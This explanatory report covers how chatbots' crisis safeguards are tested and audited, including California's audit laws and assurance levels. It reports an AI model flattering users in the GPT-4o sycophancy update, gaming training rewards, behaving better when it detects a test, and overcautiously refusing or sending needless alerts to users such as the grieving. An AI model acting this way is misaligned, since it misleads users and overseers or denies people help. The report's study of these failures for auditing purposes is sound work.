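An operator could catch every person at risk by treating everyone as suicidal, but then a woman grieving for her brother might get a hotline number each time she mentioned his death, or the chatbot might refuse to discuss it at all. People who get a cold response may also stop looking for help. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women described no longer seeking help after dismissive or judgemental responses from their doctors.

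A badly aimed filter can block safe replies and still let harmful ones through. One service in the DistressBench tests returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues gave empty replies no points, whereas a test that counted them as successful refusals would have raised the service's score.

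VERA-MH includes ten personas without suicidal thoughts, partly to detect needless alarm. Under the rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested, a chatbot gets a lower rating if it flags a nonexistent risk or keeps asking unnecessary safety questions. The rubric classes these errors as having low potential for harm. That rating seems fair for one conversation, but as the detector example shows, false alarms may happen far more often than missed crises.

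OpenAI checked for this problem when it gave ChatGPT notes about earlier safety concerns. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but less so about grief, medical questions or fiction about suicide, where needless caution is most likely. Testers should measure needless refusals on those subjects and publish the rate beside the rate of missed crises.

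### Testing again after release

The UK government's AI Security Institute has proposed a process for evaluating safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer takes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards and explain how they will stay effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
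4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the reasons.

The institute wrote these principles for misuse safeguards, which stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. Most of the process carries over to crisis protection, but the requirement in the first step has to change, because withholding all help is enough to stop a would-be attacker but would fail a suicidal teenager. The operator might require that the chatbot notice warning signs spread over 20 messages, ask about the user's safety and offer suitable help, without alarming more than a stated share of other users.

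The fourth step matters because chatbots change often, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates its update of ChatGPT's default model to 3 October, so people who tested GPT-5 that September and that November were testing different models. That update was an improvement, but an update can also make a model worse, and a test done beforehand wouldn't show it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception. Companion apps change without publishing version numbers, so outsiders may not know when to test again.

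As with hiring software, a new prompt or threshold calls for a retest, and so does a new memory feature. The retest has to be large enough to detect a change in the failure rate. If an update raised the rate from 1% to 2%, a tester who ran 300 conversations with each version would expect about three failures before the update and six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, she would need roughly 2,300 conversations with each version.

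Retests should include conversations that the model cannot have learned in training, so Rein and colleagues keep half of DistressBench private. Keeping some of the old conversations also allows a direct comparison between versions.

Even frequent retests cover only situations that somebody thought of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should continuously estimate the risk that a system in use is breaking its requirements, because users and their behaviour change after release. For crisis protection, an operator could have clinicians review a sample of conversations every week and investigate if the failure rate rises. The operator would have to allow for the number of checks, because a 5% significance test applied every week would produce two or three false warnings a year even if nothing had changed.

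Some developers already study real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an evaluation of Ash, a mental health chatbot, that began with four published test sets and then examined how Ash responded to suicide and self-harm risk in actual use. Studying real conversations avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated users, but it adds to the privacy problem raised by crisis monitoring, because people did not write these messages for researchers to read. An operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting who reads the conversations and deleting its copies after review.

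Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so independent researchers may have to ask users to donate their conversations. Collecting conversations this way is slow, and people who have been through a crisis may be among the least willing to share what they wrote.

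## What does an auditor do, and what must the auditor be able to see?

Unlike outside researchers, an auditor hired by a company may be able to read its chatbot's conversations, question staff, inspect records and run the model with its filters switched off. What the auditor can conclude depends largely on how much of this the company allows.

### An audit from start to finish

An operator might hire an auditor in 2028 to examine a companion app for teenagers and adults. They would first agree on the scope and the criteria. The scope might be the English-language app, including its voice mode, from January to June. The criteria might be three duties from Adam's Law: the crisis protocol, the two-hour daily limit and the measures against encouraging emotional reliance. The third duty needs a scoring rubric, which the auditor should write before she sees any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,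 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, argues that auditors should be free to set their own measures, because otherwise they may only confirm the ones a company has picked.

The auditor then works out what happens to a message. The phone's age signal determines the account settings, the system prompt adds rules for teenagers, the model writes a reply, a classifier scores the conversation, and a human reviewer sees any conversation that scores above the threshold. She interviews the people responsible for each step, since written procedures often leave out what everybody on the team knows. An engineer mentions that the classifier reads the transcript of a voice call only after the call ends, so a teenager in danger could talk for an hour before anyone noticed.

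Next she draws a random sample of 60 from the 9,000 conversations that the classifier flagged in the six months. She does this herself, because the operator could pick cases that it handled well. She draws a second sample from nights, weekends and voice calls, where she expects problems. She reports its results separately, because a sample taken where problems are likely can't show how common they are overall.

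Auditors call safeguards, and the procedures around them, "controls". An auditor can sometimes check that a control exists by looking once, for example at the setting that enforces the two-hour limit. But she needs evidence from the whole period to check that it operated, since somebody could have switched it off in March. So she searches the usage logs for children who passed the limit without a parent's permission, and traces each of the 60 flags from detection to the reviewer's decision.

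She also repeats some of the operator's tests. The operator reported that 588 of 600 scripted crisis conversations (98%) met its rubric. She reruns 100 of the scripts on the same version, applies the same rubric, and gets eight failures where she expected about two. Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, so she looks for a cause. She finds that the operator's grader model had passed any reply that contained a hotline number, regardless of the rest of the reply.

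Repeating old tests can't reveal problems that their designers overlooked, so she writes 300 new conversations and runs them through ordinary accounts that the operator's staff can't recognise. In half of them, a teenager states the danger plainly, and the app mishandles six of these 150 conversations (4%). In the other half, the teenager only hints at it over 20 messages, and the app mishandles 39 (26%).

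The auditor must now weigh the exceptions, the cases that did not meet the criteria. Reviewers acted within the operator's one-hour deadline on 57 of the 60 randomly selected flags. The three exceptions are 5% of the sample, though the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Their causes matter more than their number. One reviewer misread a message, which may be an isolated mistake, but the other two flags arrived on Saturday nights, when nobody was on duty. That gap probably affected every Saturday in the period, which the auditor can check by examining all the Saturday flags.

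Before the auditor reports, the operator gets a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step as long as the company can't influence the conclusions. The auditor might conclude that the operator enforced the time limit, and that it followed its crisis protocol except on Saturday nights, in voice calls and when users only hinted at danger. She might reach no conclusion on emotional reliance because her scorers disagreed too often. Her report should also list the version, the dates, the samples and anything she asked for and did not get. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

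### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can both report no serious problems in the same app after doing very different amounts of work. Accountants deal with this by stating a level of assurance. ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts, defines two levels.

**Reasonable assurance** is a high level of assurance, but not a guarantee. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. She then states her conclusion positively: in her opinion, the operator followed its crisis protocol in all material respects.

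For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and a review of the records, and she states her conclusion negatively. She writes that nothing has come to her attention that causes her to believe the operator did not follow the protocol. An auditor who had only interviewed three managers and read the protocol could honestly sign that statement about the app above, because she would not have seen the 39 conversations in which it missed the hints.

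Both conclusions cover only "material" failures, meaning those large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Accountants have rules of thumb for this, such as a percentage of profit. No such convention exists for chatbots, and an investor may consider one mishandled crisis in a thousand immaterial, but a parent may not. The auditor should therefore state her threshold in the report, preferably as a number she fixed at the start.

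One report can also give different levels of assurance for different claims, which a single label for the app would hide. Complete usage logs could support reasonable assurance about the time limit, but a few dozen conversations scored by people who often disagree could not support the same level of assurance about emotional reliance.

### What each kind of access can establish

The table shows what an auditor can learn from three kinds of access. The column on discrimination includes hiring software as well as chatbots.

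| Access | Manipulation | Discrimination | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the chatbot flatters or pressures test users | Whether paired test cases get different results | How the product answers scripted users in crisis |
| Documents and staff | Why the company chose a design and what it knew about the effects | Which groups it compared and which alternatives it rejected | Who handles a crisis flag, how fast, and what happens next |
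| Internal models and logs | How real users reacted over months | Selection rates or error rates among real people | Missed cases, and how much each safeguard contributes |

An auditor with access only to the public interface can repeat the test by De Freitas and colleagues, who said goodbye to companion apps and counted the manipulative replies. She can test the finished product this way, with its system prompt, filters and pop-ups in place. But she can't see why the operator chose those replies, and she can't use test accounts to find out whether the app disrupts real users' lives.

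Documents and interviews can supply the reasons, which matter most under laws that depend on intent, such as Texas's AI act. But staff may say less if their manager sits in on the interview.

Logs let the auditor follow real users for months, as auditing the pleading companion app would require, and calculate selection rates for hiring software. With control over the model's settings, she can also switch off one safeguard at a time. If the app handles 97% of test crises properly with its classifier on and 70% with it off, a classifier failure would be serious, so she would closely examine how the operator monitors the classifier.

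An auditor with deeper access still needs to use the product. Cantor and colleagues' comparison suggests that an auditor who tested only the API could report failures that app users rarely see. Even full access leaves gaps, because logs end when the user closes the app. They seldom show, for example, whether a teenager who received a hotline number called it.

The logs also contain some of the most private things people write. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that other industries use, such as having auditors work on company premises, giving them monitored devices, or letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. They also describe software that lets an outsider run an evaluation without seeing the underlying data. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested it only on small systems that were not in public use.

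### Four levels for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Their framework is meant for the most advanced developers and covers risks including addiction to AI, facilitation of self-harm, cyberattacks and model theft.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What could still escape her | Estimated cost |
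|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff from several teams | Problems in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
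| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become achievable that year, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust.

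The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most valuable one for users. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. She checks that the model she examined is the one the company deploys. She also compares written policies with what staff do, as the auditor in the example did when she found that nobody worked on Saturday nights.

Much of the extra effort at AAL-3 and AAL-4 goes into catching companies that hide training runs or tamper with evidence. That could matter a great deal for an agreement between rival governments. For a companion app, the same money would probably achieve more if spent on having clinicians score conversations and on a year-long study of real users.

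Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lapse when these change materially. A company's governance might need close review once or twice a year, while the behaviour of its live product needs constant automated monitoring. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses. If every edit to a system prompt counted, some conclusions would last only a few days.

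### Certifying a company or testing its product

Companies sometimes answer questions about safety by pointing to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body checks that the company does these things. Certificates normally last three years, and the certification body makes shorter visits in between to check that the company still complies.

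The standard does not set a maximum rate of missed crises or a minimum impact ratio. A company could be certified even if its app overlooked a quarter of the teenagers who hinted at suicide, provided it had a working process for assessing and responding to such risks. A certification auditor would not normally run 300 conversations to discover the 39 failures, but if she learned of them, she would ask whether the company had recorded them, made somebody responsible and checked the fix.

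A product test has the opposite limitation. It shows how one version behaved, but little about whether the company will notice when the next version gets worse. The certificate is therefore useful for judging a company that updates its chatbot every month, as long as nobody presents it as a test result. Readers should also check the scope printed on the certificate, which the company helps to define and which may cover only one office or product line.

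### What Adam's Law asks an auditor to do

The audit California requires is closer to a management-system audit than to a product test. Section 21814 of Adam's Law, which CalMatters reproduces, requires operators that admit children to have an independent "child safety audit" by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot to the public if that is later. They need another every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification, but only if their own risk assessment shows that it increases the risk to children. An operator that underestimates the risk of an update can therefore release it without a new audit.

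The auditor describes the operator's policies, assesses its internal controls in detail, and explains any material departures from the law. Her report must document the operator's own tests, but the clause doesn't plainly require her to repeat them or run new ones. The operator must give her "all documentation reasonably necessary" for her work. That could well include logs and test records, but the clause doesn't mention interviews, test accounts or access to the model. She could open an ordinary account without permission, but she couldn't switch off the filters.

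A minimal audit of this kind does not fit on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. It could examine policies more widely than an AAL-1 audit, which concentrates on one system, but omit the testing that AAL-1 always includes. The clause also doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, whereas the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms require reasonable assurance, the higher level. An operator that wants readers to take its report seriously could pay for tests and reasonable assurance.

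Few people will read the full report. The operator must write a summary and send it to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the report. A responsible officer must state that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days the operator must also write a "high-level summary" and post it on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential, and the operator may first remove trade secrets and private information. A parent could therefore read that the auditor found "some exceptions in response times" without learning about the Saturday nights. The much stricter draft in the committee's analysis required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, who would have received every report and could have shared them with researchers.

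Until 2032, the clause also exempts any operator with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year. A trade group for start-ups had objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, and audits are expensive for them. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost 3% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million, but only about 0.1% for a company just under the threshold, so cost alone does not justify such a high threshold. The exemption may also leave out many specialist companion apps, the type of product that performed worst in the Singapore tests. Exempt operators still have to follow the rest of the law.

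### Which version of the clause applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814. One applies only if another bill, AB 1405, is chaptered (entered in the state's official record of new laws) and takes effect by 1 January 2027. The other applies if that does not happen.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the state chaptered the bill on 9 September 2026, the day before Adam's Law. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, or immediately if they contain an urgency clause, as the California Senate explained for the previous year's bills. AB 1405 will be in effect by the deadline, so the version that depends on it will apply.

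The choice matters because the fallback has its own rules on auditors' independence, while the rules for the version that applies come from AB 1405. That law covers child safety audits because it applies to any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

| | Fallback version | Version that applies, with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
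| Payment that depends on the result | Expressly banned | Not mentioned, but the rule on interests probably excludes it |
| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Former employees of the operator | Not mentioned | Cannot audit matters they had a material role in during the past 12 months |
| Report | Must list the staff, their conflicts of interest and the methods | Must state the scope, the limitations and any material gaps in access |
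| Signature | Under penalty of perjury | Signed and dated, with no mention of perjury |

AB 1405's rules are more detailed and probably better overall. The duty to disclose gaps is especially useful, because an auditor who could not test the app may have to say so. But one rule is weaker than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

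However, AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors, and nobody has to register until 1 January 2029. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by that day, so operators can complete them in 2028 with unregistered auditors. Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but it may not be clear what independence means for those first audits. Operators could avoid the problem by writing AB 1405's independence rules into their contracts with auditors.

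Under another provision, AB 1405 is not to "affect the conduct of any audit" under a statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". If those dates include 2029, an operator might argue that child safety audits are entirely exempt from AB 1405. The argument looks weak because the legislature made the audit clause depend on AB 1405, but no court has considered it.

The two laws also conflict slightly over records. To protect privacy and trade secrets, Adam's Law lets an operator restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid her to copy or keep materials. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep, for at least ten years, whatever documentation she needs to show the basis of her results. The operator and auditor should agree before the audit on which records she can keep, perhaps with users' names removed.

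### Registered auditors and verification organizations

The registry will work more like a directory than a licence. Auditors must give California's Government Operations Agency their contact details, any certifications they hold, the laws they audit under and a description of their procedures, including the standards they apply. The agency will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it does not set an exam. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. Those rules already distinguish reasonable from limited assurance, so an accountant's report should at least make the level of assurance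 clear.

Finding enough competent auditors may be harder than registering them. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a letter in which industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with neither common procedures nor rules of professional conduct. The groups were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the committee saw the missing framework as the main reason California had not yet required AI audits. Two earlier laws, SB 53 on advanced models and SB 243 on companion chatbots, had lost their audit requirements before they passed.

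SB 813 addresses expertise more directly. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The auditors can charge market rates, but their fee cannot depend on the result. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards and criteria.

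*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the scheme is voluntary. No company has to hire a verification organization, and an operator can use any properly registered auditor for its child safety audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the framework to be a first step towards more required audits.

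The bill's effect on lawsuits shrank as it moved through the legislature. An early version gave developers a defence against injury claims if one of these organizations had certified their system. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a case about harm. If a family sued over a teenager's death, the operator could present its audit, and the family could reply that the auditor never tested voice calls. This seems the right result while the standards are unwritten, because developers would have a strong reason to choose lenient auditors if a certificate could block claims.

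Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 813 by making audits compulsory, but it covers a different kind of risk. The governor signed it in July 2026, and from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law addresses what Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls potentially "catastrophic risks" from those models. An auditor would check whether a company follows its plan for preventing disasters, but would have no duty to examine how its chatbot treats, for example, a lonely teenager.

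## How can a system pass its tests and audits and still fail its users?

A system can pass an audit and still fail its users if nobody tested for the failure, if the auditor examined a different version from the one people use, if the model behaved differently because it detected the test, or if the auditor had reasons to be lenient. All four problems have remedies, but they are incomplete.

### Nobody tested for the failure

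On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had added a reward signal, one of several scores that steer training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company focused too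 much on short-term feedback.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good results over a few people's impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

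OpenAI already had a criterion for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has an entire section on the subject, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial could not fill this gap because it measured whether people liked the replies, and the flattery may even have improved its results.

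By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems of personality, reliability or deception could block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would announce even small updates. An auditor could check the promise about testers' judgement by asking for cases where a tester's doubts had delayed a release.

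A sycophancy test can catch sycophancy if it recurs, but the next fault may be a different one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a broader remedy developed at OpenAI. The researchers take real conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated search then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models estimate how often known kinds occur. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and found that, before GPT-5.1's release, the method would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new way in which that model gamed its training rewards.

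The method was fairly good at predicting large changes. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the 13 changes that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it predicted 12 correctly, compared with seven for the prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies when the actual figure was 35.2.

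Williams and colleagues also replay only one reply per conversation, so they can't observe pressure that the new model builds up over many turns. They leave out temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive subjects. The method would not necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update either, because although it would have produced many flattering replies to real users' messages, somebody would still have had to treat flattery as a fault.

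Outside auditors can do something similar with public collections of chats. Williams and colleagues found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative predictions. Real messages are valuable because machine-written ones are too uniform. The UK AI Security Institute found that the questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI are much more varied than machine-written versions.

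### The auditor examined a different system

The system people use can differ from the one that was tested because of updates, system prompts or differences between an app and an API. Sometimes even the model is different. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. The firm counted those answers, so its score measures a blend of two models. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included the fallback answers and a second that treated every refusal as a failure. The blended score may be closer to what customers get, but only if they ask similar questions. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions, so the score is little guide to which model would answer a teenager in crisis.

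Memory is a less visible difference between tests and real use. A new test account lacks the months of history that a lonely user's account may hold, and OpenAI has found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Location can matter too. If an operator switched on the protections in Adam's Law only for children in California, a test run from Sacramento would not show how the system treats a child in Ohio. Auditors can record the version, settings and location of each test, use accounts with a realistic history, and repeat some tests from other places. These steps don't help if the company changes the product partway through, as Facebook did during a 2020 study of political polarisation.

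That example comes from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which focuses more on companies that treat examiners differently from other users. It cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to check its advertisements systematically.

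Fairness audits are vulnerable because so few answers can decide the result. In an audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, two altered answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues' "oblivious" audit protects against this by keeping the provider from knowing which cases count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases, such as job applications.
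2. The provider runs its system on the whole pool and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which lets the auditor detect any later change.
3. The auditor picks cases at random and looks up the answers using private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
4. She compares the selection rates. She also checks a few answers against ones she has obtained separately, for instance through the public product.

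A provider that wanted to look fairer would have to alter answers across the whole pool, and every alteration could contradict one of the auditor's check cases. The chance of detecting this is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers altered)^k

In one experiment, a simulated provider tried to hide half of the racial gap in a system that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to alter 39 answers, or 2.8%. In an oblivious audit with a pool of 2,778 cases, it had to alter 156, or 5.6%. If there are 50 check cases, and each has an 80% chance of looking like any other case to the provider, the larger share of altered answers raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. With only five check cases, the chance rises from 11% to 21%. The cryptography adds little delay, since looking up an answer in a one-gigabyte database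 took about a tenth of a second.

The protection depends on the pool resembling the cases the system handles in practice, and on neither group being very small. In an experiment where the smallest group made up 8% of the pool and the gap was tiny, the chance of detection stayed below 3% even with 50 check cases. The auditor also needs correct answers for her check cases from a source the provider can't recognise, and probably a regulator who can make the provider take part.

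Godinot and colleagues tested their method on systems that make yes-or-no decisions, so it suits hiring software better than chatbots. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the user's next message depends on its reply, so nobody could list all the conversations in advance. For chatbots, ordinary accounts that the operator's staff can't identify are still the more practical protection.

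### The model recognises the test

Even if the company treats the auditor like anyone else, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having 12 models read records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and judge which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

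Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which doesn't show that models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or that doing so changes how they act. Evidence on whether it changes their behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models.

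*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on cheating that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking an improper shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

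The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Giving it the correct objective shifted its performance in the opposite direction from giving it an incorrect one. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behavior more than whether it notices the test.

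If chatbots behave differently when they detect a test, tests with an obvious purpose are the least trustworthy. When a simulated teenager announces a suicide plan in tidy paragraphs, it is easy to guess that the tester is looking for a crisis referral. The purpose is much harder to guess when the teenager mentions lost sleep while asking for a recipe. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps by saying goodbye to them, which should also be fairly trustworthy because real users say goodbye all the time. A system prompt that orders the model to manipulate someone towards a hidden goal looks much more like an experiment.

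A larger sample does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of crisis conversations when it suspects it is being tested and 6% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations, testers will measure a failure rate of 2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the failure rate for users will be about 5.8%. Running ten times as many tests would still produce a figure of about 2%, with a narrower margin of error.

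Developers look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by searching its replies and written reasoning for remarks such as "this seems to be a test". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam makes such remarks in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. The comparison can expose unrealistic tests, but the report warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and didn't always put it into words. When it released Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. These results don't show whether the model flatters users less or has become better at spotting sycophancy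 tests.

Models may also recognise the tester. Some coding tools include the user's email address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, among other changes, when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. The effects were small on average. Still, auditors should not run tests from accounts that show their firm's name.

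The most promising remedy is to make tests resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. But replaying past conversations can't show how a model would respond to a situation that hasn't come up yet. Two researchers quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* disagree about how much this matters. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.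 Auditors probably need realistic samples to estimate how often known failures happen and invented scenarios to look for new ones.

### The auditor has reasons to be lenient

An auditor can run good tests on the right system and still soften her conclusions, because the operator usually chooses her, pays her and can hire somebody else next time. They also negotiate the audit's scope. If the operator in the earlier example had asked for an audit of text chats only, the report could have been accurate without mentioning that the crisis classifier failed to protect teenagers during voice calls.

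Vague standards make it easy for even an honest auditor to be lenient. In that example, the app mishandled 39 of the 150 conversations in which a teenager hinted at danger, or 26%. If 20 of those were borderline and the auditor gave the app the benefit of the doubt, the rate would fall to 13%, and nobody could prove her wrong. Krywko points out that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

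Giving auditors better access can make them less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. But he warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would also keep the right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive material. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial interests to influence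 the redactions.

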